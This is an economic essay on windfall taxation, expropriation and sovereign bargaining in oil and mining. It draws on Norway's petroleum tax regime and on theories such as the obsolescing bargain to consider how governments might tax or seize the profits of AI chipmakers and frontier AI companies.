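# How states have responded to extraordinary private profits, and what that implies for transformative AI

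## What counts as an extraordinary profit, and how a state can take it

Governments have often claimed a share when private companies earned far more than they needed to stay in business. Most cases come from oil and mining, where states have raised taxes on companies, rewritten their contracts, bought stakes in them, and sometimes seized their fields and mines. The same issue arises for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers and many investors expect a few of them to become enormously profitable. What a government can take, and what it loses by taking it, depends on the kind of profit.

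### Rent and quasi-rent

Economists use *economic rent* for income from an asset or activity beyond what is needed to keep it in its present use. Magalhães and De Lillo, in *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, describe it as everything above what an enterprise needs to remain in operation, and add that in theory perfect competition drives it to zero. Earning rent does not imply wrongdoing, since a company can earn it by having an unusually rich oil field.

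What a company "needs", though, depends on when one asks. Suppose an oil field costs 100 to develop and will yield oil worth 170, which will cost 30 to pump. That leaves 140 after running costs. Investors will put their money elsewhere unless they expect to get back their 100 plus a return of 10. (The example ignores the passage of time.) Before it drills, the company therefore needs 110 of the 140, and only the remaining 30 is rent.

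Once the company has spent the 100, it cannot get the money back by leaving, because a used oil well has no value elsewhere. It will keep pumping as long as sales cover the running costs. The state could therefore take nearly all of the 140 without reducing output, even though 110 of it is *quasi-rent*, meaning income that looks like surplus once an investment is sunk but was needed to persuade anyone to make the investment.

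Older definitions of rent already contain the ambiguity. David Ricardo's version, as Magalhães and De Lillo report it, subtracts the sum needed to induce a factor of production to do its work. Vilfredo Pareto's subtracts the sum needed to keep it in its present occupation. Applied to a finished oil field, Pareto's wording makes all 140 rent. (Some tax writers also use "quasi-rent" more loosely, for high returns that will not last.)

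A tax on the true rent does not change the decision to drill. At a rate of 80%, the state collects 24 and the company keeps 116, still more than the 110 it needs. In general, let *S* be the surplus over running costs and *N* the amount investors need, so that the rent is *S* − *N*. A company that pays a share *t* of the rent keeps (1 − *t*)(*S* − *N*) on top of what it needs. This amount is positive whenever the rent is positive and *t* is below 100%, so the tax does not make any worthwhile field unprofitable to develop.

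If the state taxes the whole 140, the company keeps (1 − *t*)*S* and will drill only if that is at least *N*. The highest tax rate at which it will still drill is 30/140, or about 21%. At 50% the company keeps 70. It continues pumping its existing field, because 70 is better than nothing, but does not develop another like it. Even a very low tax stops the company from developing a field that would only just have broken even without it.

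The revenue therefore arrives now, while the cost comes later, as a field that nobody develops. (Raymond Vernon's *obsolescing bargain*, the idea that a foreign investor loses bargaining power once its money is sunk and its skills can be replaced, starts from this fact.)

In practice, the effect of taxes is less all-or-nothing than the example suggests, because most fields are not right at the margin. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) cites simulations by Deacon in which production and property taxes cut a field's lifetime output by 4.8% to 6.5%, while corporate income taxes barely changed it. Other work it cites found somewhat larger effects, especially from progressive taxes. These effects are modest, but the studies leave out the possibility of expropriation, so they are weak guidance on how investors treat a government that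 has just taken the profit from a finished field.

Rent is also much easier to define than to measure. Suppose the company drilled three dry holes, at a cost of 10 each, before it found this field. The 30 then only covers the cost of those failures, so a tax based on the successful field alone falls on quasi-rent.

### Windfalls

A *windfall tax* is a special tax on profits judged to come from luck, price rises or privilege rather than the company's own decisions. The standard case is profit from a jump in the oil price. Magalhães and De Lillo contrast this with the high return on a new discovery, which the company took risks to make. They also borrow the legal scholar Eric Kades's example of a gifted athlete, who earns a great deal of rent but trained for it, so the income is not a windfall. They concede that the line is somewhat arbitrary outside the clear cases, but argue that the other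 categories in tax law are no less arbitrary.

Windfalls are usually measured against expectations. For instance, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the oil and gas industry's windfall for 2026 at $495 billion, meaning cash beyond what the industry expected before the US-Israel war with Iran (cited in an economist's article republished by Georgia Tech, 2026). Companies had already decided to invest without this money, so taxing it seems harmless unless they count on occasional price spikes to make up for slumps. To the extent that they do, the spike is quasi-rent too.

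In the textbook version of the tax, which the same article describes, a company pays tax only on what remains after it deducts all its costs, including exploration, and a normal rate of return. Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax and Norway's special petroleum tax come closest to this. Under two bills now in the US Congress, by contrast, price alone would trigger the tax. One, from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Ro Khanna, would charge half the difference between the current oil price and the 2025 average of $69. At July's average of $84, a company would owe $7.50 on each barrel, even if the barrel had cost $80 to find and produce and so earned only $4 before the tax.

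### From taxes to seizure

The table applies the main instruments, from mildest to most severe, to the finished field in the example. The rates and payments are invented.

| Instrument | What the state does | State's gain | Who runs the field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit tax | Takes 25% of the accounting profit of 40 | 10 | Company |
| Royalty | Takes 10% of sales of 170, whatever the costs | 17 | Company |
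| Windfall tax | Takes half of an extra 50 that a price rise brings in | 25 | Company |
| Forced renegotiation | Threatens to cancel the licence unless the company accepts a 40% royalty | 68 | Company, on new terms |
| Compulsory share transfer | Takes half the field, worth 70, and pays 30 | 40 | Both, or the state |
| Nationalisation with payment | Takes the field and pays between 100 (its cost) and 140 (its value) | 0 to 40 | State |
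| Seizure without payment | Takes the field and pays nothing | 140 | State |

In practice, governments combine the milder instruments. In Egypt, Stroebel and van Benthem found royalties that typically ran between 45% and 63.75% of production, a revenue tax of about 10%, a 40% corporate income tax, and fixed bonuses. Economists use the term *government take* for the share of a project's net income that the state receives from all of these and any shareholding it has.

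The rows are ordered by how far the state overrides the owner, but the state's gains do not rise in the same order. Taking income and taking control are separate acts, and a government may want only one of them. A government that nationalises a company at full value gains control but makes no money on the deal. Britain taxes North Sea oil and gas profits at a combined rate of 78%, according to the Georgia Tech article, but private companies still run the fields. A government can also gain control without taking income or ownership, by securing a veto over what a company sells and to whom. When such powers accumulate through regulation, contracts, vetoes or minority shares, people call it *soft nationalisation*.

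*Expropriation* means a state's taking of private property or of most of its value, with or without payment. Under this definition, it is hard to separate expropriation from taxation, because a 100% tax on the 140 costs the company exactly as much as seizure would. Stroebel and van Benthem use the term broadly, counting tax increases and forced changes in the division of revenue as partial expropriation. One of their examples is the Sakhalin field, where in 2006 Russia made Shell cut its share from 55% to 27.5% for $7.5 billion, a price widely thought far too low. Their list of recent expropriations also includes Algeria and China in 2006, and elsewhere they name both countries as users of windfall profits taxes. A lawyer who uses the word only for the loss of legal title would count fewer cases.

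The amount a state takes does not determine whether it is a tax or an expropriation. Suppose the original contract had given the state half of any price rise. The company would have allowed for that before it drilled, and nobody would call the resulting 25 an expropriation. If the contract promised fixed terms and the state unexpectedly demands the same 25, the company has a grievance. The dispute is therefore largely about what the company was promised. The answer matters financially to both sides because a state generally has to pay compensation for taking property, but not for taxing it. Any count of expropriations also depends on where someone decides taxation ends, so two studies of the same decade may disagree.

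### Who earns the AI profits now

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any kind of system that has this effect. It is stricter than the definition of a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology that can transform many sectors. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) lists the computer, electricity and the internal combustion engine as earlier examples of general-purpose technologies.

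AI could be transformative without making any company extraordinarily rich. If many companies sell similar systems, competition passes most of the gain to customers. O’Keefe and colleagues think a few firms might instead come to dominate AI, because serving one more customer costs little and abilities learned on one task can carry over to others, though they acknowledge that economists are far from agreement. They define a "windfall" by size alone, whether or not luck was involved, and suggest a threshold of annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of gross world product, currently somewhat over a trillion dollars.

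No company has reached the threshold yet, and the nearest are chipmakers. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA, which designs the leading AI processors, reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion and its operating income was $77.5 billion. Four such quarters would bring operating income to $310 billion, perhaps a quarter of the threshold.

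The memory chips that sit beside those processors come mostly from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, which hold about two-thirds of the world market. Samsung's operating profit for July to September was $80.5 billion, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung rake in a record* (2026), though that covers the whole company and not just AI chips. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK Hynix's operating profit for the same quarter was $62.8 billion, or 80% of its revenue.

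A margin of 80% during a shortage surely contains a good deal of rent, but it is hard to say how much. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to put about $599 billion into a new chipmaking hub, and the prospect of high prices helps make such a plan attractive. Some of today's profit therefore serves the same purpose as the 110 in the oil example.

*Frontier AI companies*, the developers of the most capable general models, look quite different. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the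 previous quarter, so it is close to break-even.

OpenAI is well below it. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives its sales for the same period, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion. Its annualised revenue has since stayed at roughly $50 billion, about 20% below what the company expected, according to press reports summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

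Chipmakers earn today's large AI profits, while the profits of frontier AI companies are mostly expectations, held as share value. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price, implying a value of around $2.2 trillion. For investors to earn 8% a year on that value, Anthropic would eventually need annual profits of roughly $175 billion.

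This changes how much each instrument would raise. A windfall or ordinary tax on Anthropic's current profits would raise almost nothing, whereas a compulsory transfer of a tenth of its shares would give the state more than $200 billion on paper, before any market reaction. The distinction between rent and quasi-rent will also matter. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If large profits follow, much of the apparent surplus will be a return on that spending, and the company and the tax authorities will have opposing incentives when they estimate how much.

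People disagree about how governments would respond if those profits did arrive on the scale that transformative AI might bring. Some expect governments to seize large profits, because a government that can take a fortune will eventually find a reason to. Others expect governments that answer to courts, legislatures and voters to tax the companies and settle with them. Some think technology companies will keep a stronger bargaining position than any government, since their assets can move and their skills are hard to replace. Others believe that governments will want control of the technology more than they want the money.

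## The case that large profits invite seizure

The expectation that governments will seize very large profits comes mostly from the history of oil and mining companies abroad. Several economists have argued that ordinary governments, responding to ordinary incentives, will seize profits when they are large enough. Their argument matters for other industries because the history would be a poor guide to them if each seizure had required an unusually greedy or ideological ruler.

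### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known version of the argument is Vernon's obsolescing bargain, from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out its steps, from a multinational company's arrival in a host state (a foreign country where it operates) to the state's rewriting of the company's terms.

At the start, the state has copper in the ground but lacks the capital and skill to extract it. The company has both and could take them to another country, so the state offers low taxes or other favourable terms. Both sides expect to gain, but the company gets the better deal because it has better alternatives.

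Once the company has built the mine, its money is sunk, so its threat to leave loses most of its force. Eden and colleagues describe the company's assets as hostages. Over the following years, local people learn the business and local firms that could run the mine appear, so the state needs the foreign company less and less.

If the mine then proves far more profitable than either side expected, and the company sends the profits home, officials see a large sum leaving every year and little arriving in return. They demand new terms, which according to Eden and colleagues can range "from higher taxes to complete expropriation". The state may have been sincere when it made the original offer, but it no longer has the problem that the offer was meant to solve.

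High prices make a company more vulnerable to seizure. Engel and Fischer, in *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation*, point out that mines and oil fields normally run at full capacity, so a price rise multiplies profit without any increase in output. To the public, the company seems to be getting rich without doing anything new. If it is foreign, it also has few political allies.

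The bargain is a theory about foreign companies, mainly in natural resources (later studies found the pattern much weaker in manufacturing), but most frontier AI companies face their own governments. Vernon later saw some of the same tension between companies and their home governments. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) finds a suggestion in Vernon's last book, from 1998, that rich countries' governments had begun to ask their own multinationals, "What have you done for me lately?" This suggestion falls well short of a theory of when a government would seize a domestic company.

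### Contracts that no court can enforce

A contract that rules out changes offers limited protection against seizure, because a sovereign state can break it. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, note that an international centre for investment disputes can issue binding judgments but ultimately cannot extract more compensation than the state is willing to pay.

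The company's own government may not be much help either. In the 1960s, the US Congress required the president to suspend aid to any country that expropriated American investments and did not meet its obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall report that the president used this law only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka had nationalised the fuel distribution facilities of Texaco and other American companies. With no more aid to lose, Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all of the companies' remaining facilities.

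A deal with a sovereign therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company chooses each year how much to invest. The value of the year's output, *r*, depends on that investment and on luck, such as the world price. The state can accept its agreed payment, *t*, or confiscate all of *r*, after which the company never invests again. Let *V* be the value, as of next year, of everything the state can expect from then on if it keeps the deal, and let *a* be the weight it gives to next year relative to this one. The state keeps the deal if

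*t* + *aV* ≥ *r*.

The condition depends on the state and the company expecting to keep dealing with each other. If both knew which year was the last, the state would confiscate everything that year, and the company would foresee this and not invest.

The best contract for the company starts with a small investment, so that there is little to confiscate, and postpones the state's payments, so that the state always has more to come. As the payments get closer, *V* rises and the company can safely invest more. Investment never falls along this path, though it may level off below the efficient amount. In Thomas and Worrall's simplest example, the plant produces nothing in half of all years. If both sides value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year, then under Thomas and Worrall's formula investment grows by about half after each good year until it reaches the efficient level.

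No seizure happens under this contract, because its terms satisfy the condition in every year. The risk of seizure still keeps investment too low in the early years, so a long period without expropriations does not prove that companies feel safe. The contract also shifts income towards the state over time, much as Vernon described, except that both parties planned the shift.

Companies and governments have made arrangements of this kind. Under "fade-in" agreements, popular in the early 1970s, foreign owners gradually transferred their shares to the host country. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," an executive explained. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*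 (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) examines the oil majors' projects that began production between 1974 and 1999 and finds that investment, production and tax payments all came later in countries with weak property rights, as the theory predicts.

Still, governments do sometimes seize companies. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) built a model in which governments nationalise oil companies even though doing so is inefficient. In a VoxEU article, the three economists ask why a government would respond to a high oil price by expropriating a company when it could tax it more. A tax that rose with the price would bring in the money and leave the company with a reason to keep investing.

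Their answer is that neither side can rely on the other. An earlier version of the paper, Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin's *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, states the problem in two halves: the government cannot commit to leaving the company alone, and the company cannot commit to paying high taxes. Only the government's interest in future revenue holds the arrangement together, along with whatever checks there are on the people in office. When the price is unusually high, the field is worth a great deal today compared with the more ordinary years to come, and the threat of losing those years may not be enough. (Their data on oil nationalisations since 1960 fit this account.)

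Investors' threat to stay away is also weaker in practice than in Thomas and Worrall's model, where a cheated company never returns. Engel and Fischer describe a cycle in which governments take more than the contract allows when prices are high, then offer generous terms to attract investors when prices are low. Zambia privatised its copper mines on generous terms in 2000, when copper prices were low. By 2007 the price had soared and the government was planning to raise royalties and other taxes, according to a press report quoted in Engel and Fischer's 2008 working paper. A government has less reason to fear driving investors away if it expects them to come back.

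### A worked seizure rule

An example with invented numbers shows how a government can honour a deal for years and then break it. An oil field earns a rent of 10 in a normal year, and the contract gives the state half. If the state seized the field, it would keep all the rent, but under state managers the rent would fall by 40%, to 6 a year. Everyone expects future years to be normal, and the state values all of them together at nine times a normal year.

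| This year | State's income if it honours the deal (this year + later years) | State's income if it seizes (this year + later years) | Gain from seizing, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: rent 10, state's share 50% | 5 + 45 = 50 | 6 + 54 = 60 | 10 |
| Boom: rent 100, state's share 50% | 50 + 45 = 95 | 60 + 54 = 114 | 19 |
| Boom: rent 100, state's share 60% | 60 + 45 = 105 | 60 + 54 = 114 | 9 |

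Seizure also brings losses, from legal awards, sanctions, reduced investment and opposition at home. Suppose these total 15. In a normal year, the state would lose 15 to gain 10, so it honours the deal. In the boom, it would gain 19 for the same losses, so it seizes the field, even though the government is no less honest or more radical than before.

If this year's rent is *R* and the state's share is *s*, the gain is (0.6 − *s*)*R* + 9, where the 9 comes from later years. At a 50% share, the gain exceeds 15 when the rent exceeds 60.

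The boom-year seizure wastes nearly all of what the company loses. The company loses 95, with 50 from this year and 45 from later years, while the state gains only 4 after paying the cost of seizing. Of the other 91, 76 is lost through worse management and 15 is spent on the seizure.

A slightly better offer would have prevented the seizure. If the state's share rises to 60% in the boom, the gain from seizing falls to 9 and the state keeps to the deal. Even a 54% share would be enough, and it would cost the company only 4. But the state has to receive the money. Suppose the contract says 60%, but the company shifts enough profit abroad that the state collects only 53%. The gain from seizing is then 16, and the state seizes. Engel and Fischer report that companies have often abused profit-sharing clauses in roughly this way, by manipulating the prices at which their subsidiaries trade with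 each other, and that the resulting public anger makes expropriation more likely.

The argument also depends on how well the state can run the field. In the example, the state gains from running it because bad management loses 40% of the rent, less than the 50% the company was taking. If bad management lost 60%, the state would earn only 4 in a normal year, compared with 5 under the contract. Seizing the field would then leave the state worse off by 10 in a normal year and 19 in the boom, even before any sanctions or lawsuits. Larger profits therefore strengthen the temptation to seize an asset only when the state can run it reasonably well.

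When a state can seize profits, lasting ones are much more tempting than a brief boom. If the rent stayed at 100 permanently and the state's share stayed at 50%, the state would gain 100 from seizing, not 19. A cost of 15 would hardly matter, though the cost might well grow with the company.

Engel and Fischer would write the larger state share into the contract from the beginning. In their model, the state doesn't expropriate a company whose profits stay below some threshold. Above it, the company expects to lose a growing portion of each extra dollar, and every expropriation wastes part of what the state takes, for example on legal disputes. If the project can pay for itself without crossing the threshold, the best contract avoids the risk of expropriation by keeping profits below it.

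If it can't, the best contract puts a cap on the company's total operating profit over the life of the project, in present value. The company keeps everything up to the cap and the state takes everything above it, which works like a windfall tax. The cap is just high enough for investors to break even on average after allowing for the remaining risk of expropriation. The government could find the right figure by auction, awarding the project to whichever company will accept the lowest cap, without having to know the cost of the mine or the probability of seizure. (Salvador Allende's government in Chile drew its line at a 12% annual profit, but did so afterwards, when it was working out compensation for the copper mines it had nationalised.)

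Under a strict cap, the state might wait years for its first payment, which would itself cause resentment, so Engel and Fischer suggest spreading the tax over the life of the project. A company that has reached its cap also has no reason to cut costs. Where the company's effort matters, they therefore recommend that the state's share rise with profits but never take everything. Effort surely matters in AI development, since the company's work creates most of the value. Their model takes the risk of expropriation as given rather than deriving it from what a government wants, so it is more useful for designing a contract than for predicting a seizure.

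### Who applies this to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) applies this argument to companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he suggests that these companies may be more vulnerable to expropriation than defence contractors are, especially if they earn "prodigious windfall profits from an intelligence explosion". Their wealth and power would make them "a tempting political target".

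Bostrom's comparison with defence contractors is mostly about how politically difficult seizure would be. Contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. But AGI companies would probably employ few people for their size, and the public might blame them for mass unemployment. A government could also justify intervention on national security grounds. In the worked example's terms, the rent would be enormous and domestic opposition to seizure fairly weak.

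Bostrom borrows several of his remedies from oil and mining companies. An AGI company could hold some of its intellectual property overseas and spread its data centres across several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. It could also sell shares widely, including to political and business elites, who would then lose money in a seizure. His most unusual suggestion is to give a group of foreign governments cryptographic keys that would let enough of them, acting together, shut down American data centres if the US government broke its promises. He presents these measures as precautions and acknowledges that the US government normally respects corporate property.

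Thomas and Worrall's point about final years could make the danger greater. A government usually holds back because it wants the company to keep investing. If officials believed that a particular AI system could do all later research by itself, they might think they no longer needed the company. The outcome would depend largely on whether they were right and whether they could run the system without the people who built it.

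Other warnings about nationalisation rest on different reasons. In March 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they expected to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports this and a milder comment from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a government project might be a better way to build AGI but that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes public ownership if the companies fail financially, which is nearly the opposite of a seizure prompted by profits.

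*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) raises the possibility that the US government could take control of Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so the size of any discount would determine whether seizure was worthwhile. In the worked example, seizing the company in the boom year would leave the government worse off if it had to pay even 5 in compensation.

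The comparison with oil has another weakness for countries that host foreign AI companies. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare early oil concessions with the "sovereign AI" services that companies now sell to governments. They note that oil companies came for a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. A host state that seized an oil field still had the oil, but one that seizes a data centre would not get the foreign company's next model, which may be the most valuable part.

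### The same theory predicts renegotiation

Critics can accept nearly all of this reasoning and still reject the conclusion. Vernon argues that the terms will get worse for the company, which could simply mean a higher tax. In the worked example, a tax that takes a 60% share in the boom brings the state an extra 10, compared with 4 from seizure after costs, and the company would also much prefer the tax. On these numbers, seizure makes sense only if something prevents the two sides from reaching or keeping such a deal, as when the state can't collect the tax or the company doesn't believe that the demands will stop there.

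Governments have used the whole range. In the boom of the 2000s, Algeria introduced a windfall tax of 5% to 50% on oil profits earned when the price was above $30 a barrel. Peru obtained "voluntary contributions" worth $757 million from investors. Ecuador first claimed half of the oil companies' windfall profits and then, in 2007, raised its share to 99%, though the companies kept their fields. Even Britain, which is not known for expropriation, changed its basic North Sea tax rate several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45% to 75%, as Thomas and Worrall mention.

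When Venezuela demanded control of foreign oil projects in 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned theirs, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up their controlling interests and stayed. All six faced the same high oil price, so the price alone can't explain who left.

This weakens the prediction of seizure more than the theory. High profits give a government a reason to demand more, and the company can't easily resist because there is no outside enforcer. Whether the company pays more tax or loses its assets depends on how well the two sides can bargain, which the size of the profit does not determine.

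So far, American politicians have mostly demanded a share. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a sovereign wealth fund to receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). Taking half of the companies' shares without payment would be much closer to expropriation than to an ordinary tax. All these proposals came before the frontier AI companies had large profits to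 take, so they are weak evidence of what the same politicians would demand in a real boom.

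## The case that constrained governments tax and settle instead

Most of those American proposals are for taxes or shares. A second group of observers would expect this, because they think a government that answers to courts, a legislature and voters will tax a very profitable company, or settle with it, and leave the owners in place. Such a government may be as greedy as any other, but if it can credibly promise not to seize a company, it should be able to collect more over time than a government that can't.

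### What a believable promise is worth

Suppose again that an oil field costs 100 to develop and earns 140 after running costs, and that investors need 110 to make it worthwhile. If they trust the state completely, up to 30 is available for taxes. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the state will seize everything, they need 137.5 in the other four cases to average 110. That leaves at most 2.5 for taxes, even if the state never intended to seize anything.

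A state that seizes the field gets up to 140, once. A state with a trusted 80% tax on rent gets 24 from each field, which adds up to more than 140 by the sixth, without discounting later revenue. The argument therefore depends on officials expecting more fields. If they expect only one worth having, seizure still pays better unless something else stops them.

Courts can stop them by making the state pay. In the earlier boom-year example, the state gained 19 by seizing a field, before any costs, while the company lost 95. A court that awarded the company its full loss would leave the state 76 worse off. This protection should matter most when a government is desperate or about to lose office, because it then cares little about future investment. (Whether countries with stronger constraints on the executive really seize less often is a separate, statistical question.)

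But courts generally protect companies' property better than they protect companies from tax changes. A legislature can raise a tax by an ordinary vote, and Britain changed its North Sea rate several times in four years despite its independent courts and regular elections. So constraints on government may prevent seizure without giving companies stable taxes, which the argument also depends on. Norway, the usual model, took more than twenty years to develop stable taxes.

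### Norway's petroleum tax

In 1962 Phillips Petroleum asked for exclusive rights to Norway's waters, and the government refused (Lund, *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum*, 2014). Oil companies approached Denmark at about the same time, and it gave one consortium a monopoly (World Oil, 2016). Norway awarded its first licences in 1965 on fairly mild terms, with a company tax of 41.8% and a 10% royalty. Drillers made the first find in late 1969.

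The terms then became much harsher. In 1972 the state founded its own oil company, Statoil, and gave it shares in licences while the other partners paid its part of the exploration costs. In 1975 the state added a special petroleum tax, which brought the combined rate to 75.8%. Parliament raised this to 85.8% in 1980, when oil was expensive, and cut it to 80.8% in 1986, after the price collapsed. The rate has been 78% since 1992.

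So far, Norway looks much like a case of the obsolescing bargain. It offered easy terms before anyone had found oil and demanded more afterwards, even requiring Mobil to eventually hand over operation of the Statfjord field to Statoil. But the private companies kept their shares in the licences, and the state built up its own stake mainly by reserving part of each new licence.

Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, the official account, gives today's rates as 22% for the ordinary company tax and 71.8% for the special tax. Companies deduct the first tax before calculating the second, so the combined rate is about 78% (0.22 + 0.718 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.78).

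Norway's 78% tax discourages drilling much less than a tax that high normally would, because the state bears costs at almost the same rate as it takes income. A company deducts its whole investment from the special tax base immediately and can set losses on one field against income from another. If it has no income, the state refunds the special-tax value of the loss the following year.

In the example, the state in effect pays 78 of the field's cost of 100 and takes 109.2 of the 140. (This simplifies slightly, since the ordinary tax spreads the deduction for investment over six years.) The company pays 22 and receives 30.8, more than the 24.2 it needs, so it still drills. The state gets 78% of the rent, plus a normal return on the 78 it put in.

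The treatment of losses matters just as much. Suppose the company first drilled three dry holes at 10 each, which uses up all the rent. Under the Norwegian method, it spends 28.6 in total and receives 30.8, so the venture is just worthwhile, as it would be without any tax. If the state shared only the costs of the successful field, the company would spend 52 to receive the same 30.8.

On top of the tax, the state owns between zero and 58% of each licence and pays that share of the costs. Where it owns 58%, it takes that share of the income and taxes the remaining 42% at 78%, for a total of about 91%. The state took over most of these holdings from Statoil under a 1984 compromise between the largest parties, who thought too much money was passing through the company. Officials also set the prices at which companies must value oil sold to their own affiliates, which limits the profit-shifting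 that has undermined such arrangements elsewhere.

As late as 2003, companies complained about the 78% rate and, according to World Oil, wanted the special tax cut from 50% to 25%. They did not get the cut, yet Lund counts more than 50 companies on the Norwegian shelf in 2007–2011, up from 30 in 2000–2002. Higher oil prices must have helped, but the increase began while the price was still low, and better treatment of losses made entry easier.

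A stable tax rate also brings in a great deal during a boom. The combined rate was still 78% in 2022, when gas prices soared, and the government projected petroleum tax revenue of 884 billion kroner ($89 billion) for that year, a record according to Law360's *Norway Expects A Record $89B In Petroleum Tax Revenue*. The estimate for 2025 was only 374 billion kroner.

The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Did the U.K. Miss Out on £400 Billion Worth of Oil Revenue?* finds that Norway earned more than twice as much per barrel as Britain. Part of the difference came from Norway's ownership stakes, though, and the two countries' fields and production dates also differed.

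Norway has also changed the terms in the companies' favour. When oil demand collapsed in 2020, parliament let them deduct 124 from the special tax base for every 100 they invested. At the 56% special rate then in force, and with the ordinary tax, the state bore about 91 of the 100, so a project could lose money overall and still be profitable for the company. A 2022 reform replaced these temporary rules with the present system. When the government proposed it in *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system*, the petroleum minister stressed the need for early clarity and hoped for broad political support.

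Norway's parliament created the country's *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund, in 1990, and the fund received its first deposit in 1996. The state's net petroleum income goes into the fund, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only its expected real return, which they now estimate at 3% a year. A minister who took more from the oil companies during a boom could therefore spend little of the extra money before the next election. This probably makes the tax promise more credible, although the spending limit is a political guideline that parliament could abandon.

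### What Norway had before the oil

Other countries would find Norway's tax hard to copy, even though it is easy to describe. Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, emphasise that Norway entered its oil era with a mature democracy and a civil service that had already regulated other natural resources. Officials studied the oil industry before the first commercial discovery, so they did not have to rely on the companies to explain it. Norway also had well-established courts, and its constitution had promised full compensation for seized property since 1814.

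Norway could also wait, because its income per head in 1970 was close to the average for rich countries. The government chose which companies would share each licence and could favour those that had behaved well. Companies sharing a licence had a reason to watch each other, since inflated costs at one reduced the others' profits. American companies had an extra reason to tolerate the tax, because the United States did not tax their Norwegian income again.

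A poorer state may be unable to make the same offer. It would have to pay most exploration costs before it knew whether there was any oil, and companies might doubt its promise to refund their losses. If they did, they would expect to pay the 78% rate on their gains and bear the losses themselves. Lund suggests starting slowly, perhaps with a lower rate, and taking larger state shares only in new licences, so that the government keeps its promises on existing ones.

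Copying how Norway organises its oil sector can also fail. Norway separates its national oil company from its policy ministry and technical regulator (Thurber, Hults and Heller, *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, 2011). The Natural Resource Governance Institute finds that many attempts to establish this separation fail, and that countries with weak administrations have done better by concentrating resources in the national company.

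The United States has most of what Norway had, and Poleg's *How to Tax AI Profits* proposes that it treat innovation as Norway treats oil. The government would put part of its taxes on capital gains and corporate windfalls into a "National Success Fund", without nationalising anything. The comparison is weakest on ownership, because Norwegians regarded the oil as national property before any company arrived, whereas AI companies can argue that they created what the state would tax.

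### From taxing work to taxing capital

AI could also destroy much of the present tax base. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, as Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax if machines can do virtually all economically valuable work, which is what they mean by transformative AI. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

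Let *α* be the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and let *ε* measure how much people cut their work when the state taxes it. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, but less than 10% when capital receives nine-tenths. All US taxes now raise about 25% of output. Output might grow enough for labour taxes to raise more money than they do today, but they would still not apply to most income.

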